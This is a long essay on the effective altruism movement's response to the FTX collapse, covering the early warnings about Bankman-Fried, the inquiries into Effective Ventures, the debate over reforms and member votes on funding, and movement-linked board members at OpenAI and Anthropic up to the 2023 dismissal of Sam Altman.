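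He gave a good reason why the worries faded. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would collapse, but it and FTX made billions. The main investor in the dispute had kept some money in the firm. By 2022 some of the old critics were advising the Future Fund, choosing its grants or accepting them, and some were trading on FTX. One of these critics wrote in a private document in March 2023 that saying anything more negative about Bankman-Fried during the boom would have felt like refusing to learn from being wrong.

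A commenter thought this evidence worthless because anyone who stayed on good terms with FTX stayed close to its money. That objection is fair for people who took grants or jobs, but less fair for those who kept their own savings on the exchange, one of whom had most of his there. They would have moved their savings if they had believed the owner was a thief. But the critics had changed their minds about whether Bankman-Fried could run a company, and FTX's profits did not show that he had stopped lying.

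### Dishonest, or stealing?

None of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 warned of a specific crime. One told TIME there had been no "smoking gun". Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, when FTX opened, so nobody who left Alameda in 2018 could have seen it. They could at most warn that Bankman-Fried was the sort of person who might commit fraud.

A rough calculation shows how much that was worth. West once estimated that 1–2% of companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator that reached a valuation of $100 million had faced serious allegations of fraud. Take 2% as the starting point, and suppose that colleagues are five times as likely to report lying to investors when a founder will go on to commit a major fraud as when he won't. The odds of fraud become

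(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 5 ≈ 0.10

or a probability of about 9%. If FTX's later success with investors and auditors then halved the odds, the probability would fall to about 5%. The factor of five is a guess, but any reasonable figure leads to the same place. The warnings made fraud several times more likely and still left it unlikely.

Some people did put the risk that high. A commenter on MacAskill's post had kept a log of predictions, and in November 2021 he gave a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose money. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. He argued against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund and told one person several of his concerns, but that person later forgot most of them. He cut his estimate to 5% in March 2022, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. Also in March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 1.3% chance that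 FTX would default on any customer funds during the year.

A probability of 5% or 10% is far too low to justify accusing a man of theft, but high enough to justify keeping him off a charity's board, checking how his company is run before building a $100 million fund on it, and declining to vouch for him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who was interested in investing. Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" MacAskill later said he had only wanted the two to talk, and that he hated having helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation. He blamed a halo effect, in which people who admire one quality in someone, such as dedication to charity, assume he has others, such as integrity.

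A more pointed warning came that July. *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker* quotes the magazine's report of a message in a private Slack group for the movement's senior figures. The contributor who posted it said a government official had told them about investigating someone for a crime and then noticing that the person was on the Centre's board. The person was Bankman-Fried, who had left the board three years earlier. The contributor added that Bankman-Fried's reputation might get much worse and called this a public relations risk. A member of the group said hardly anyone responded, and MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the message.

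The message said that an official was investigating the movement's second-largest donor. It did not say that customers' money was missing, but the news was still serious enough to call a lawyer, and the group seems to have treated it as a matter of publicity. When the magazine published the exchange, one reader of the forum post about it was mainly upset by the leak, because a community needs private channels it can trust. Most communities do, but this channel connected the people who ran the charities with the people who should have been checking on them.

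### What the inquiries examined

EV hired the law firm Mintz in December 2022 to investigate its relationship with FTX. Over nine months the lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee of EV had known about the fraud. EV has not published the report. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, said that publication could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive EV's legal privilege, its right to keep communications with its lawyers secret.

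Outsiders have disagreed about how much Mintz covered. The anonymous post repeats a suggestion that the firm only tried to establish whether anyone knew of the fraud. Rob Bensinger, a forum member who had called the investigation narrow, corrected his post *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* to say that he had probably made it sound narrower than it was. Robinson said that EV had also wanted to know whether anyone's conduct should affect their fitness for influential positions. If Mintz reached a conclusion about that, EV has not shared it. The one published finding answers the charge of complicity, which few people had made, but leaves open who heard the 2018 warnings and what they did. Mintz was working for EV, so it was not investigating Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy.

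The investigation also kept MacAskill, a central witness, quiet. He had a blog post about FTX ready in March 2023, but Mintz objected that his public statements might influence other witnesses. MacAskill recalls that Mintz came close to saying it would resign if he published.

The Charity Commission opened its inquiry on 19 December 2022, a month after EV's British charity reported the FTX bankruptcy as a serious incident. Unlike Mintz, the Commission could compel people to hand over information, and it used that power several times. Its finding that the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" covers only what they did after the collapse.

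The Charity Commission was more critical of the charity's financial management in earlier years. It had financial policies, but staff did not follow them and nobody reviewed them regularly as the charity's income grew. The charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

The Commission did not name the two trustees with FTX roles, but Robinson identified them as Beckstead and MacAskill. The Commission found that these roles made it unclear whether the two men were acting for the charity or for the foundation at any given time. The charity's governing document had rules on conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise or report one. The Commission saw no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. EV stressed the finding that there was no evidence of unmanaged conflicts, which does not mean there were no conflicts. Beckstead had one,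 however honestly he handled it, because he ran a foundation that was giving money to a charity he also governed.

After the collapse, the other trustees excluded both men from all discussions of FTX, and both resigned during the inquiry. The exclusion was proper, but it meant the board could not consult the two members who knew the donor best during the worst crisis in the charity's history. The Commission's published findings do not mention the 2018 warnings. They cover only the British charity, although most of the FTX money went to the American one.

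Robinson's long account, published in October 2024, gives the fullest description of how EV worked before November 2022. EV's dozen or so projects had combined budgets of over $100 million. It had no chief executives, so the volunteer boards made the executive decisions. Its one in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the British projects, and the American charity had no equivalent. Trustees gave EV more hours than most charity trustees give, but had to divide them among so many projects that each got too little attention. The boards had begun to discuss reforms but had not made most of them.

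In one of Robinson's examples, some projects in 2022 spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In practice they were spending EV's general funds, which nobody had assigned to them, and EV had no procedure for a project that ran out of money. A finance director who insisted on receiving the grants before projects spent them would have prevented this without knowing anything about Bankman-Fried.

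### Could anyone have known?

The usual defence, which Kulveit made, is that professional investors missed the problem too. A commenter on *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill's post from the week of the collapse, added that anyone who had seen the collapse coming could have made billions by betting against the company. One answer is that the leaders knew Bankman-Fried personally.

Another is that investors had less reason to look. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 25% chance that a company is a fraud and worth nothing, and a 75% chance that its value will triple. The expected return is

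0.75 × 3 = 2.25

times the stake, so the investment is a good one even with a large chance of fraud. To the investor, losing everything to a crook is no worse than losing it to a competitor, and Sequoia wrote afterwards that taking risks was its business. A charity is in a different position. If its donor's company simply fails, it keeps what it has received. If the donor turns out to be a thief, it may have to return money it has already spent, and its name appears in the newspapers next to his. So the investors' willingness to buy shares was weak evidence that FTX was honest, and charities had more reason than investors to check.

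EV's present screening tool searches for court cases, investigations and press reports of misconduct, but before 2022 there was little of that kind to find about Bankman-Fried. Robinson doubts that even EV's stricter current process would have caught him, and thinks catching him would have required an expert audit of FTX.

FTX's audits reassured people, but a commenter on *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, a post by the former EV board member Rebecca Kagan, pointed out that the auditors were small firms that gave no opinion on FTX's internal controls, as their reports made clear. The commenter thought a competent forensic accountant would have seen within days that customers' money was mixed with the company's. No charity could have forced FTX to admit one, but the people setting up the Future Fund could have asked for this as a condition of lending their names, and a refusal would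 have been informative.

They could also have asked easier questions about how FTX was run. It had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. MacAskill now thinks that knowing this would have helped more than pooling everyone's opinions of Bankman-Fried's character. Anyone advising Bankman-Fried's foundation could have found these gaps by asking who was on the board, though the gaps would not have proved theft. A commenter asked whether the fund's team had known about them in early 2022, but MacAskill's post does not include an answer.

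Another crypto donor to the Centre, BitMEX co-founder Ben Delo, had faced American charges in 2020 for failing to guard against money laundering. Semafor reported that the Centre then announced a policy of checking all its donors and said it had hired a firm to research those giving more than $20,000 a year. Robinson could not tell how much effort went into such checks before November 2022. Nobody has said publicly what they found about Bankman-Fried, whose giving would soon reach several hundred times the $20,000 threshold.

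West and a colleague, Gina Stuessy, tried to find out how often large donors get into trouble. They searched for lawsuits and crimes involving 115 of the 232 people who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. A quarter had faced accusations of financial misconduct, and courts had found against 10%. About 4% had spent at least a day in prison. Critics objected that the 10% included civil judgments, which need less proof than criminal convictions, and that the fair comparison was with other very rich people, whom the two had not studied. Both objections are right, and they matter if the question is whether philanthropists are unusually crooked. They matter less to a charity deciding how carefully to check its donors. If each of five large donors has an independent 10% chance of such a judgment at some point, the chance that at least one of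 them gets one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

West took this as a reason to give up on rumour as a defence. He wanted checks that run whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. A commenter under Kagan's post similarly argued that no one would trust a bank whose protection against fraud was the hope that its executives would hear gossip. Another commenter replied that "rumour" was the wrong word for accounts of dishonesty from people who had witnessed it themselves.

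Those people offered testimony that was more useful in this case than any database search. The two kinds of check would have worked best together, with the testimony as the reason to ask for the expensive audit.

Nobody could have known about the theft, but nearly everything else was knowable. Several leaders had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless and, by most accounts, had also heard that he was dishonest. Anyone could have learned that his company lacked basic controls.

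### Cowen's inference

Cowen wrote that the Future Fund's failure to foresee its own end made him sceptical that its people could predict existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), which arise in far more complex and distant systems.

Many forum members thought Cowen's argument played on the word "existential", and the blogger Scott Alexander parodied it. Failing to foresee FTX's collapse does not show that the movement's forecasts of existential risk are wrong. One reply granted that general competence carries over a little between subjects, but argued that a poor record at predicting pandemics would count far more against a pandemic forecast than a poor record at judging crypto firms. Another noted that the fund had run an open competition for project ideas, so Cowen could have proposed an investigation of FTX himself and perhaps won a prize. A more sympathetic reader said that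 the great many people in the movement who studied dangers to the world relied on the very few who watched for dangers to the movement.

The replies refute Cowen's inference as he stated it, but a narrower version holds. Some forecasts about AI depend on whether particular founders will keep their promises when billions of dollars are at stake, and the movement's leaders got that judgement wrong. MacAskill drew this lesson himself, writing that having "good people" in charge does not make up for an industry with little regulation, and that he had the future behaviour of AI companies in mind.

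### The argument over a public investigation

Soon after the collapse, *CEA EV OP RP should engage an independent investigator* urged the movement's main organisations to hire someone, probably a lawyer, whom members could contact in confidence. It argued for acting quickly because anyone who had known of the fraud could use a delay to hide evidence. No such inquiry followed. In April 2024 Kagan disclosed that she had resigned from EV's board in 2023 over how EV and other leaders had handled FTX. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown no interest in reform. She asked for an external investigation with public results.

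The anonymous post made the detailed case three months later. Its author thought it very unlikely that any leader had known of the fraud or should have foreseen it, but complained that different people each knew only part of the facts, so nobody could separate reasonable decisions from mistakes. No leader had publicly acknowledged the reported 2018 and 2019 reviews of Bankman-Fried or explained what happened to the Slack warning. The author argued that an investigator could publish the main events and still protect innocent people's names.

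In his October 2024 account, Robinson set out the case against an investigation. He wrote that one could aim to restore trust, which requires naming who did what, or to improve institutions, which requires new information about what went wrong. Either would require finding something that the courts and many journalists had missed. The people who know such things have legal and personal reasons not to talk, and would probably want anonymity and vague wording if they did. A report on those terms would convince few sceptics. Outsiders would not believe an investigator from within the movement, and he doubted that one from outside would understand it. He also pointed to the cost, since legal fees for Mintz and related work had come to more than $750,000, on top of a great deal of staff time.

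The cost is the weakest part of his argument, since it is under 3% of what EV paid to settle with the FTX estate. His point about reluctant witnesses is much stronger, but it applies mainly to private conversations. The organisations could say, without hiring anyone, whether the Centre's trustees discussed Bankman-Fried in 2018, what they decided, and who checked the Future Fund's donor before the launch. They may have minutes and emails that cover this.

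People also disagree about why the investigation never happened. Someone involved in the response to FTX told Bensinger that the reasons were mainly lack of time and practical difficulties. According to *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and had urged an investigation for about a year and a half, did not believe that leaders' wishes played so small a part.

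A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* offered an explanation that does not assume bad faith. After a scandal, most large charities have to satisfy many donors who are not friends of the management and who can insist on an inquiry. EV depended on one donor, Open Philanthropy, for its survival, and that donor was close to being an insider. Karnofsky, one of the three people whom TIME's sources said they had warned, had been Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. Robinson had worked there before joining EV, and by the time he argued against an investigation he was also running the Centre. Ordinary members asked for an inquiry on the forum, but they had no grants to withhold.

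## 2023 to 2024: which reforms were made and which were refused

After FTX failed, critics asked the movement for dozens of changes. Effective Ventures (EV) made many of the ordinary ones, such as hiring chief executives and checking its donors. The movement's largest donor rejected the most ambitious change, letting members vote on how to spend the money.

### What the critics asked for

James Fodor, a long-standing member of the movement, argued in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* that FTX was one of a series of governance failures. In 2009 someone stole more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group with weak financial oversight. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept poor records and changed executives often between 2016 and 2019, and 80,000 Hours kept inadequate financial records in 2018. Fodor thought members liked talking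 about philosophy and found governance dull. He wanted every organisation to settle who answers to whom, how it makes and records decisions, and how someone with little power can complain about someone with a lot. His examples show that the problem recurred, but he had no data on whether other movements do better.

Cremer wanted to change who holds power. In the Vox essay that Griffes shared, she recalled saying on a podcast in May 2022 that the movement had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She had written a list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*, for funders who said they wanted to support criticism. She left out the reasons for individual items and offered to write them only if funders showed that it was worth her time.

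She was most confident in her proposals to protect whistleblowers, publish each organisation's funding sources and report conflicts of interest in grantmaking. She also wanted every organisation to halve its reliance on the movement's own funders within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good. Under this proposal, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which got about two thirds of its income from Open Philanthropy in 2020, would have had to find a third of its budget elsewhere.

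Cremer also proposed that the movement be making its funding decisions collectively within five years, starting with small experiments. Several small pots of money in a low-risk cause would each be allocated by a different voting method, with subject experts always taking part. One option was quadratic voting, in which casting n votes for a proposal uses n² credits, so people can express strong preferences but use up their credits quickly when they do. Meanwhile, a random sample of members would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

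In January 2023, an anonymous group called ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, an 84-minute essay that borrowed many of Cremer's ideas. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a forum post written in reply, quotes the essay's boldest demands, which were for donors to put much of their wealth into trusts controlled by the movement's organisations, and for Open Philanthropy and other big funders to split into smaller independent bodies within three years. The group also wanted members to be able to elect and recall the movement's leaders.

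| Kind of demand | Examples | Response by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on donors | Judge donors' ethics and the stability of their wealth; publish a list of unacceptable sources | EV researched its larger donors and kept a private list of people whose money it would refuse |
| Checks on leaders | Declare conflicts of interest; open organisations to outside audits and journalists | EV tightened its conflict rules and replaced both boards, but declined to run a public investigation |
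| Protection for whistleblowers | Legal, financial and social support across the movement | EV improved its own procedure, and a reform project published advice for others |
| Member votes | Collective decisions on grants; elected leaders | Moskovitz rejected votes on grants, and MacAskill thought a membership system would be extremely hard to set up |

A common reply was that critics were using FTX to promote changes they already wanted. One commenter thought the anonymous essay's proposals would turn effective altruism into ordinary left-wing environmentalism, which already had far more money. Another pointed out that two of the essay's demands conflicted, because an organisation that hires experts who do not share its aims and then lets its staff run it may stop pursuing those aims.

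Cremer told the New Yorker that her proposals were not meant to catch a specific risk. That is reasonable, but it means each proposal needs some justification besides FTX. Choosing donors partly by the stability of their wealth would have helped in 2022, but member votes on grants probably would not have, because ordinary members knew less about Bankman-Fried than the leaders did, and most admired him.

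*If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* expressed surprise at how little public discussion Cremer's list received after FTX. It considered whistleblower protection obviously worth having and democratic funding harder to arrange. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* suggested paying people in advance to turn such ideas into detailed plans. It argued that even sceptics should want this, because writing out a bad idea in full exposes its weaknesses. The suggestion would have answered Cremer's complaint about unpaid work and given her critics more precise proposals to argue against.

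### What Effective Ventures changed

EV had outgrown its management, and most of its changes addressed that problem. Robinson said that EV made the changes on its own initiative, before the Charity Commission reported, and that many would have been wise even without FTX. Howie Lempel became interim chief executive of the British charity in November 2022, and Robinson took the same job at the American one two months later. This allowed two full-time managers to make urgent decisions that had previously needed agreement among volunteer trustees.

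By October 2024, everyone who had been on either of EV's boards when FTX collapsed had left. Some could contribute little because they had to stay out of FTX business. Others were exhausted, wanted to do other work or disagreed with the movement's leaders, and one faced allegations of sexual misconduct. In choosing their replacements, EV gave more weight to experience of running organisations and less to philosophy. It asked candidates about possible conflicts and scandals, contacted referees they had not chosen, and let the heads of its projects object.

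Some of the old difficulties remained. Trustees still had to know the movement well, and people who do are likely to have friends or former employers in it. Robinson ran both the American charity and one of its projects, the Centre for Effective Altruism, because EV could not find anyone suitable to take over as head of the charity.

To avoid again spending grants that had not arrived, as had happened with FTX's, EV set conditions for when a project could spend money, required projects to keep enough in reserve to survive a crisis, and decided what would happen if a project ran out of money. Trustees now had to disclose their investments, gifts and close relationships on forms, and declare any conflict of interest each time the board voted. Under those rules, Beckstead's and MacAskill's roles at FTX would have come up regularly. Robinson worried that trustees had begun to recuse themselves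 from too many decisions, which deprived the boards of useful votes.

EV already had a whistleblowing policy, but some staff may not have known about it. EV named several people to contact, set up anonymous forms that went straight to the boards, and gave British staff a source of independent advice. It did not promise complete confidentiality, since an investigation might require revealing who had complained. These rules protected people who worked for EV. The managers who accused Bankman-Fried of dishonesty in 2018 worked for Alameda, so they would have needed something closer to the movement-wide scheme that Cremer proposed.

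EV also began to check the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000, a threshold equal to less than 0.1% of the money the two charities received in 2023. EV became more willing to refuse money because of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and at least one project decided not to approach a potential donor because of concerns about their character. By October 2024, EV had not returned any donations because of these checks.

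Robinson admitted that even these checks would probably have missed FTX's fraud, so a charity has to be able to survive accepting stolen money. Rules against spending grants before they arrive help with that, whether or not anyone suspects the donor. The greater willingness to judge donors' character might also have mattered in 2022, because leaders had received detailed complaints about Bankman-Fried's character. But EV would have had to act on those complaints while he was offering tens of millions of dollars, and it has not yet had to refuse that much money.

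Robinson concluded that the movement undervalued professional experience, especially in law and finance. A commenter who had pressed EV to hire more outside experts reviewed the major problems he knew of there and found that such experts had done better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many. Another reader thought this comparison unfair to the outsiders, who had often arrived after insiders had decided what to do. EV's experience with lawyers fits both views, because it needed their expertise but found some of their advice far too broad.

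A reform project also wrote guides to whistleblowing and to conflicts of interest in grantmaking, according to The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads out forum posts. The project's organisers lacked the capacity for larger work they thought worthwhile, including more investigation of suspicious people and organisations and shared management of risks across the movement. Most of the reforms applied only within a single charity, whereas this larger work might have brought together what different people knew about Bankman-Fried.

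### Breaking up the charity

Towards the end of 2023, the boards of EV began turning all its projects into independent organisations, which most of the projects wanted. Robinson gave the dispute over public statements about FTX as an example of why they were better apart. The Centre for Effective Altruism and MacAskill may have wanted to say more, but any resulting lawsuit could have cost every project money, including those with no interest in FTX. From November 2022, staff needed central approval for anything they said about FTX, and EV lifted most of the restrictions only in February 2023. Robinson thought the policy had contributed to a loss of trust in the movement's leaders, though he was unsure whether it had been a mistake.

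A large charity with many projects is also a tempting target for a lawsuit, and its trustees have little time for each project. Robinson saw almost no benefit in Longview and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, sharing a legal entity. Both had left EV by October 2024, along with several other projects, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was still preparing to leave. The boards expected the process to take up to two years, which would have meant finishing around the end of 2025. EV would then probably dissolve.

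After separating, each project had to handle its own payroll, accounts and legal work, which is hardest for small projects. Robinson thought it could be useful for someone else to start a new fiscal sponsor. Separation also did not make funding less concentrated. Two former EV projects no longer have to pay for each other's lawsuits, but if both rely on Open Philanthropy, they can still lose most of their income at the same time.

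### MacAskill's case for spreading power

After FTX, MacAskill, in *William MacAskill's Shortform*, favoured strong governance over judging leaders' characters, which he summed up as "trust but verify". In June 2023, in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, he described the movement as having "the worst of both worlds", because outsiders blamed all of it for what any part did, yet nobody was in charge of the whole or could make its parts work together.

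MacAskill described effective altruism as a "do-ocracy", in which whoever wants something done does it. When two organisers thought the Centre for Effective Altruism was serving some student groups badly, they started a rival project, and Open Philanthropy paid for it. But he also named 17 senior figures, including himself, who had all worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures. He wrote that Open Philanthropy allocated around 70% of the money for building the movement, and that anyone planning such a project with a budget of $1 million a year or more would probably need its support.

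The 70% is a rough figure. A footnote in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* explains that MacAskill took it from a chart of known funding between 2012 and 2023 and left out the Future Fund. It therefore describes about a decade of giving, and Open Philanthropy's share in 2023 may have been quite different. Luke Ding, the former currency trader who had invested in Alameda, agreed that Open Philanthropy supplied the large majority but thought the chart missed a lot of other money. His own donations were more than three times the total it showed for "other donors", and he thought the true total for that group could be over 15 times as high. If the group made up a share x of the original total, multiplying it by 15 would reduce Open Philanthropy's share to

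0.70 ÷ (1 + 14x)

With x at 2%, the result is about 55%. It stays above half only if x is below about 3%.

Ding also named Longview as a project that spent over $1 million a year without Open Philanthropy's money. He later added that an exceptional new project of that size could probably find other funders, but partly by taking money from existing projects. So MacAskill somewhat overstated large projects' dependence on one funder, though even by Ding's account they had few alternatives.

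MacAskill leaned towards spreading power further, though he was very unsure. The strongest arguments against this were that a central body could deal with people who harm the whole movement, and that it is easier to split things up later than to bring them back together. The arguments in favour were that competition improves services, and that a movement that defers to its founders may never correct their mistakes. His main reason was that nobody could enforce central decisions, since anyone can start a project and call it effective altruism. He wanted more large donors and a new regranting programme, and planned to leave EV's British board and stop acting as the movement's public face. He expected about half of EV's projects to become independent, but within months the boards decided that all of them should.

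He also wanted some work centralised, such as having an organisation watch for major threats to the movement. He hoped the movement would become like an academic field such as philosophy, where journals and professional associations provide services but do not tell anyone what to think.

The philosopher Michael Plant replied that, by MacAskill's own description, the movement was already highly centralised, because one funder had most of the money, one charity ran the shared institutions, and all the senior people came from one or the other. A commenter answered that the organisations made their own plans and that Open Philanthropy did not threaten to cut off those that disagreed. Plant's point about how much power Open Philanthropy had matters more for governance than the commenter's point about how it used that power, because a funder's restraint can end when its staff or donors change.

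### Why members did not get a vote

Moskovitz read Cremer's proposals and, by his own account, seriously considered letting the community make funding decisions. In the comments on *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, he said he had given up on the idea because he could not see how to decide who belonged to the community. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who now ran a group that favoured choosing decision-makers by lottery. Rosenstein told him that the only workable electorates were the residents of a place or the whole world.

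Moskovitz feared that people would join just to take control of the money. He mentioned an attempted takeover of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, in 2015. A membership fee would do little to prevent this. Plant guessed that the movement had about 10,000 people. If all of them paid $150 a year, the fees would raise $1.5 million, and a rival group could outvote them by signing up 10,001 supporters for about the same sum. The rival group would then control a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars.

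He also thought a wider vote would favour popular causes over neglected ones. He cited a climate fund that was among the top-rated on the website of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The fund's manager replied that so much climate money followed one mainstream approach that other approaches remained neglected. Moskovitz had grown sceptical of this argument, because many clever climate funders were now looking for the same gaps. It is hard to judge voters by whether they pick the right cause, since the experts in this exchange disagreed about that too.

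When people discussed electing leaders, some feared that the most eager voters would be those who came for the social life, and that they would understand strategy less well than full-time staff. The anonymous essay had argued that groups often judge better than individuals, and that one experienced person and three newcomers will probably reach better answers together than the experienced person alone. Cremer tried to combine expertise with group judgment by giving experts a place in every vote. A small trial could have tested how well this works.

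Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, questioned why effective altruists in particular should vote. The usual moral case for democracy is that people should have a say over what affects them, which would extend the vote well beyond a movement people choose to join. One commenter said that effective altruists had no better claim to decide where bednets go than the Kenyans who would sleep under them. Berger's argument is a good reason not to call member votes democratic, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to one couple and their staff, a group that includes even fewer of the people affected. He thought gaining information was a better reason to involve more people, which might mean regranting or forecasting contests instead of elections.

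The title of the post makes a different objection, that the money belongs to the donors. A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure disputed this, arguing that many people had given up lucrative careers to do the movement's work while others earned money to fund it. If both sides understood this as a bargain, the workers had a claim on some of the money in the donors' accounts. Lightcone's pay reflects this idea. It offers people 30% less than they could earn in industry, so someone who could earn $300,000 a year would give up $90,000 of it.

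The argument is strongest for donors who took high-paying jobs as part of such an arrangement. It is weaker for Moskovitz, who earned his fortune from Facebook without one. The commenter thought each person's control should depend on how much good they had already done, rather than everyone having an equal vote. That would leave most members with very little control.

Plant's proposal avoided the ownership problem because it left donors in control of their money. He wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism to become a society whose members pay a fee and elect its officers, because it ran the conferences and other shared institutions. Members of Effective Altruism Norway already elected its board and paid fees, which roughly covered the annual meeting. Most of the organisation's budget came from a grant from the Centre, but between 2018 and 2021 the board raised the money for the director's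 salary from private donors, so it could have returned the grant and kept at least one employee if the two organisations had fallen out.

Critics of the plan said that an international society would face the same dependence, on a much larger scale. Fees would cover a small part of its costs, and if its members voted for something Open Philanthropy disliked, the funder could pay someone else to run the conferences. Plant admitted that he had no simple answer to the dominance of one donor. But members could still have run cheap and influential projects such as the forum, and the Norwegian example suggests that even a little independent income helps a lot.

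Several commenters proposed smaller trials. Members could vote on grants that Open Philanthropy judged just above or below its standard, or on how to divide a small pot. Voters could be staff of the movement's organisations, people accepted to its conferences or past donors to EA Funds, and a board could keep a veto. Moskovitz replied that each safeguard made the system less democratic, and that adding enough of them would lead back to ordinary institutions. That is a fair objection to calling the system democratic, but a trial would still have shown whether members chose better or worse grants than the staff. The danger of a takeover is also much smaller with only $1 million at stake.

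Moskovitz said he would have liked to share the decisions, because he disliked the responsibility. He suggested that an appeals board might hear complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation by the funder. Open Philanthropy would keep the formal power to decide but would have strong reasons to follow the board's advice. He thought the forum was filling that role for the time being.

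## 2023 onwards: directors and trustees with movement ties at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. This became the $30 million grant, spread over three years, that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board in March 2017. He and one other director oversaw OpenAI's safety and governance work.

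Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justified the grant more by the partnership than by the money. It argued that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a laboratory building the most advanced systems would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research and for work on future policy problems.

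Open Philanthropy also disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. All four later held governing roles at OpenAI or Anthropic. The Amodeis co-founded Anthropic and sit on its board, and Christiano has been a trustee at Anthropic and a director of OpenAI's non-profit.

### Was the seat worth buying?

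Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. But the grant was small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had pledged. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement, because a funder known for worrying about AI risk now publicly supported a company building AI.

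Other critics thought the money sped up AI development, leaving less time to prepare for its dangers. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would probably have turned to commercial investors sooner without the grant. That is plausible, but frontier research depends partly on luck, and the grant may still have sped it up by paying for more attempts.

Open Philanthropy planned to assess after three years whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Supporters have since said that Karnofsky got the other leaders to spend more time on safety, but that legal limits kept them from giving details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the largest AI safety grant of its time achieved its main purpose.

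Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board that September.

### Four votes out of six

By then OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary, which its non-profit board controlled. Investors could not elect directors, and a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without the investors' consent. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority was five. Three left that year and were not replaced, which reduced the majority to four.

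Two of the remaining six, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had clear ties to effective altruism. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of EV's British charity when FTX failed. The other four were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of both Sutskever and D'Angelo to remove Altman.

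Four OpenAI directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Sutskever, one of the four directors, changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned within days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

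Toner gave the examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. He had also tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The directors gave him no warning because they expected him to mobilise against them.

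Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked it with the other people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

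### An effective altruist coup?

Many people in Silicon Valley came to believe that effective altruists had removed Altman to slow AI down. The vote counts against this, because the removal needed the support of D'Angelo, who had no known ties to the movement. So does the review that OpenAI's new board commissioned from a law firm. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. Altman's critics had reason to be wary of that finding, because the new directors chose the reviewers and published only a summary.

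Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary implies. If a chief executive misinforms the board about safety processes, a director who cares only about honest management and one who fears human extinction both have grounds to dismiss him. Toner and McCauley probably cared more about that part of the complaint than most directors would. Still, none of the evidence shows that they wanted to remove Altman because of a doctrine specific to effective altruism, and the accusations against him would worry an ordinary board.

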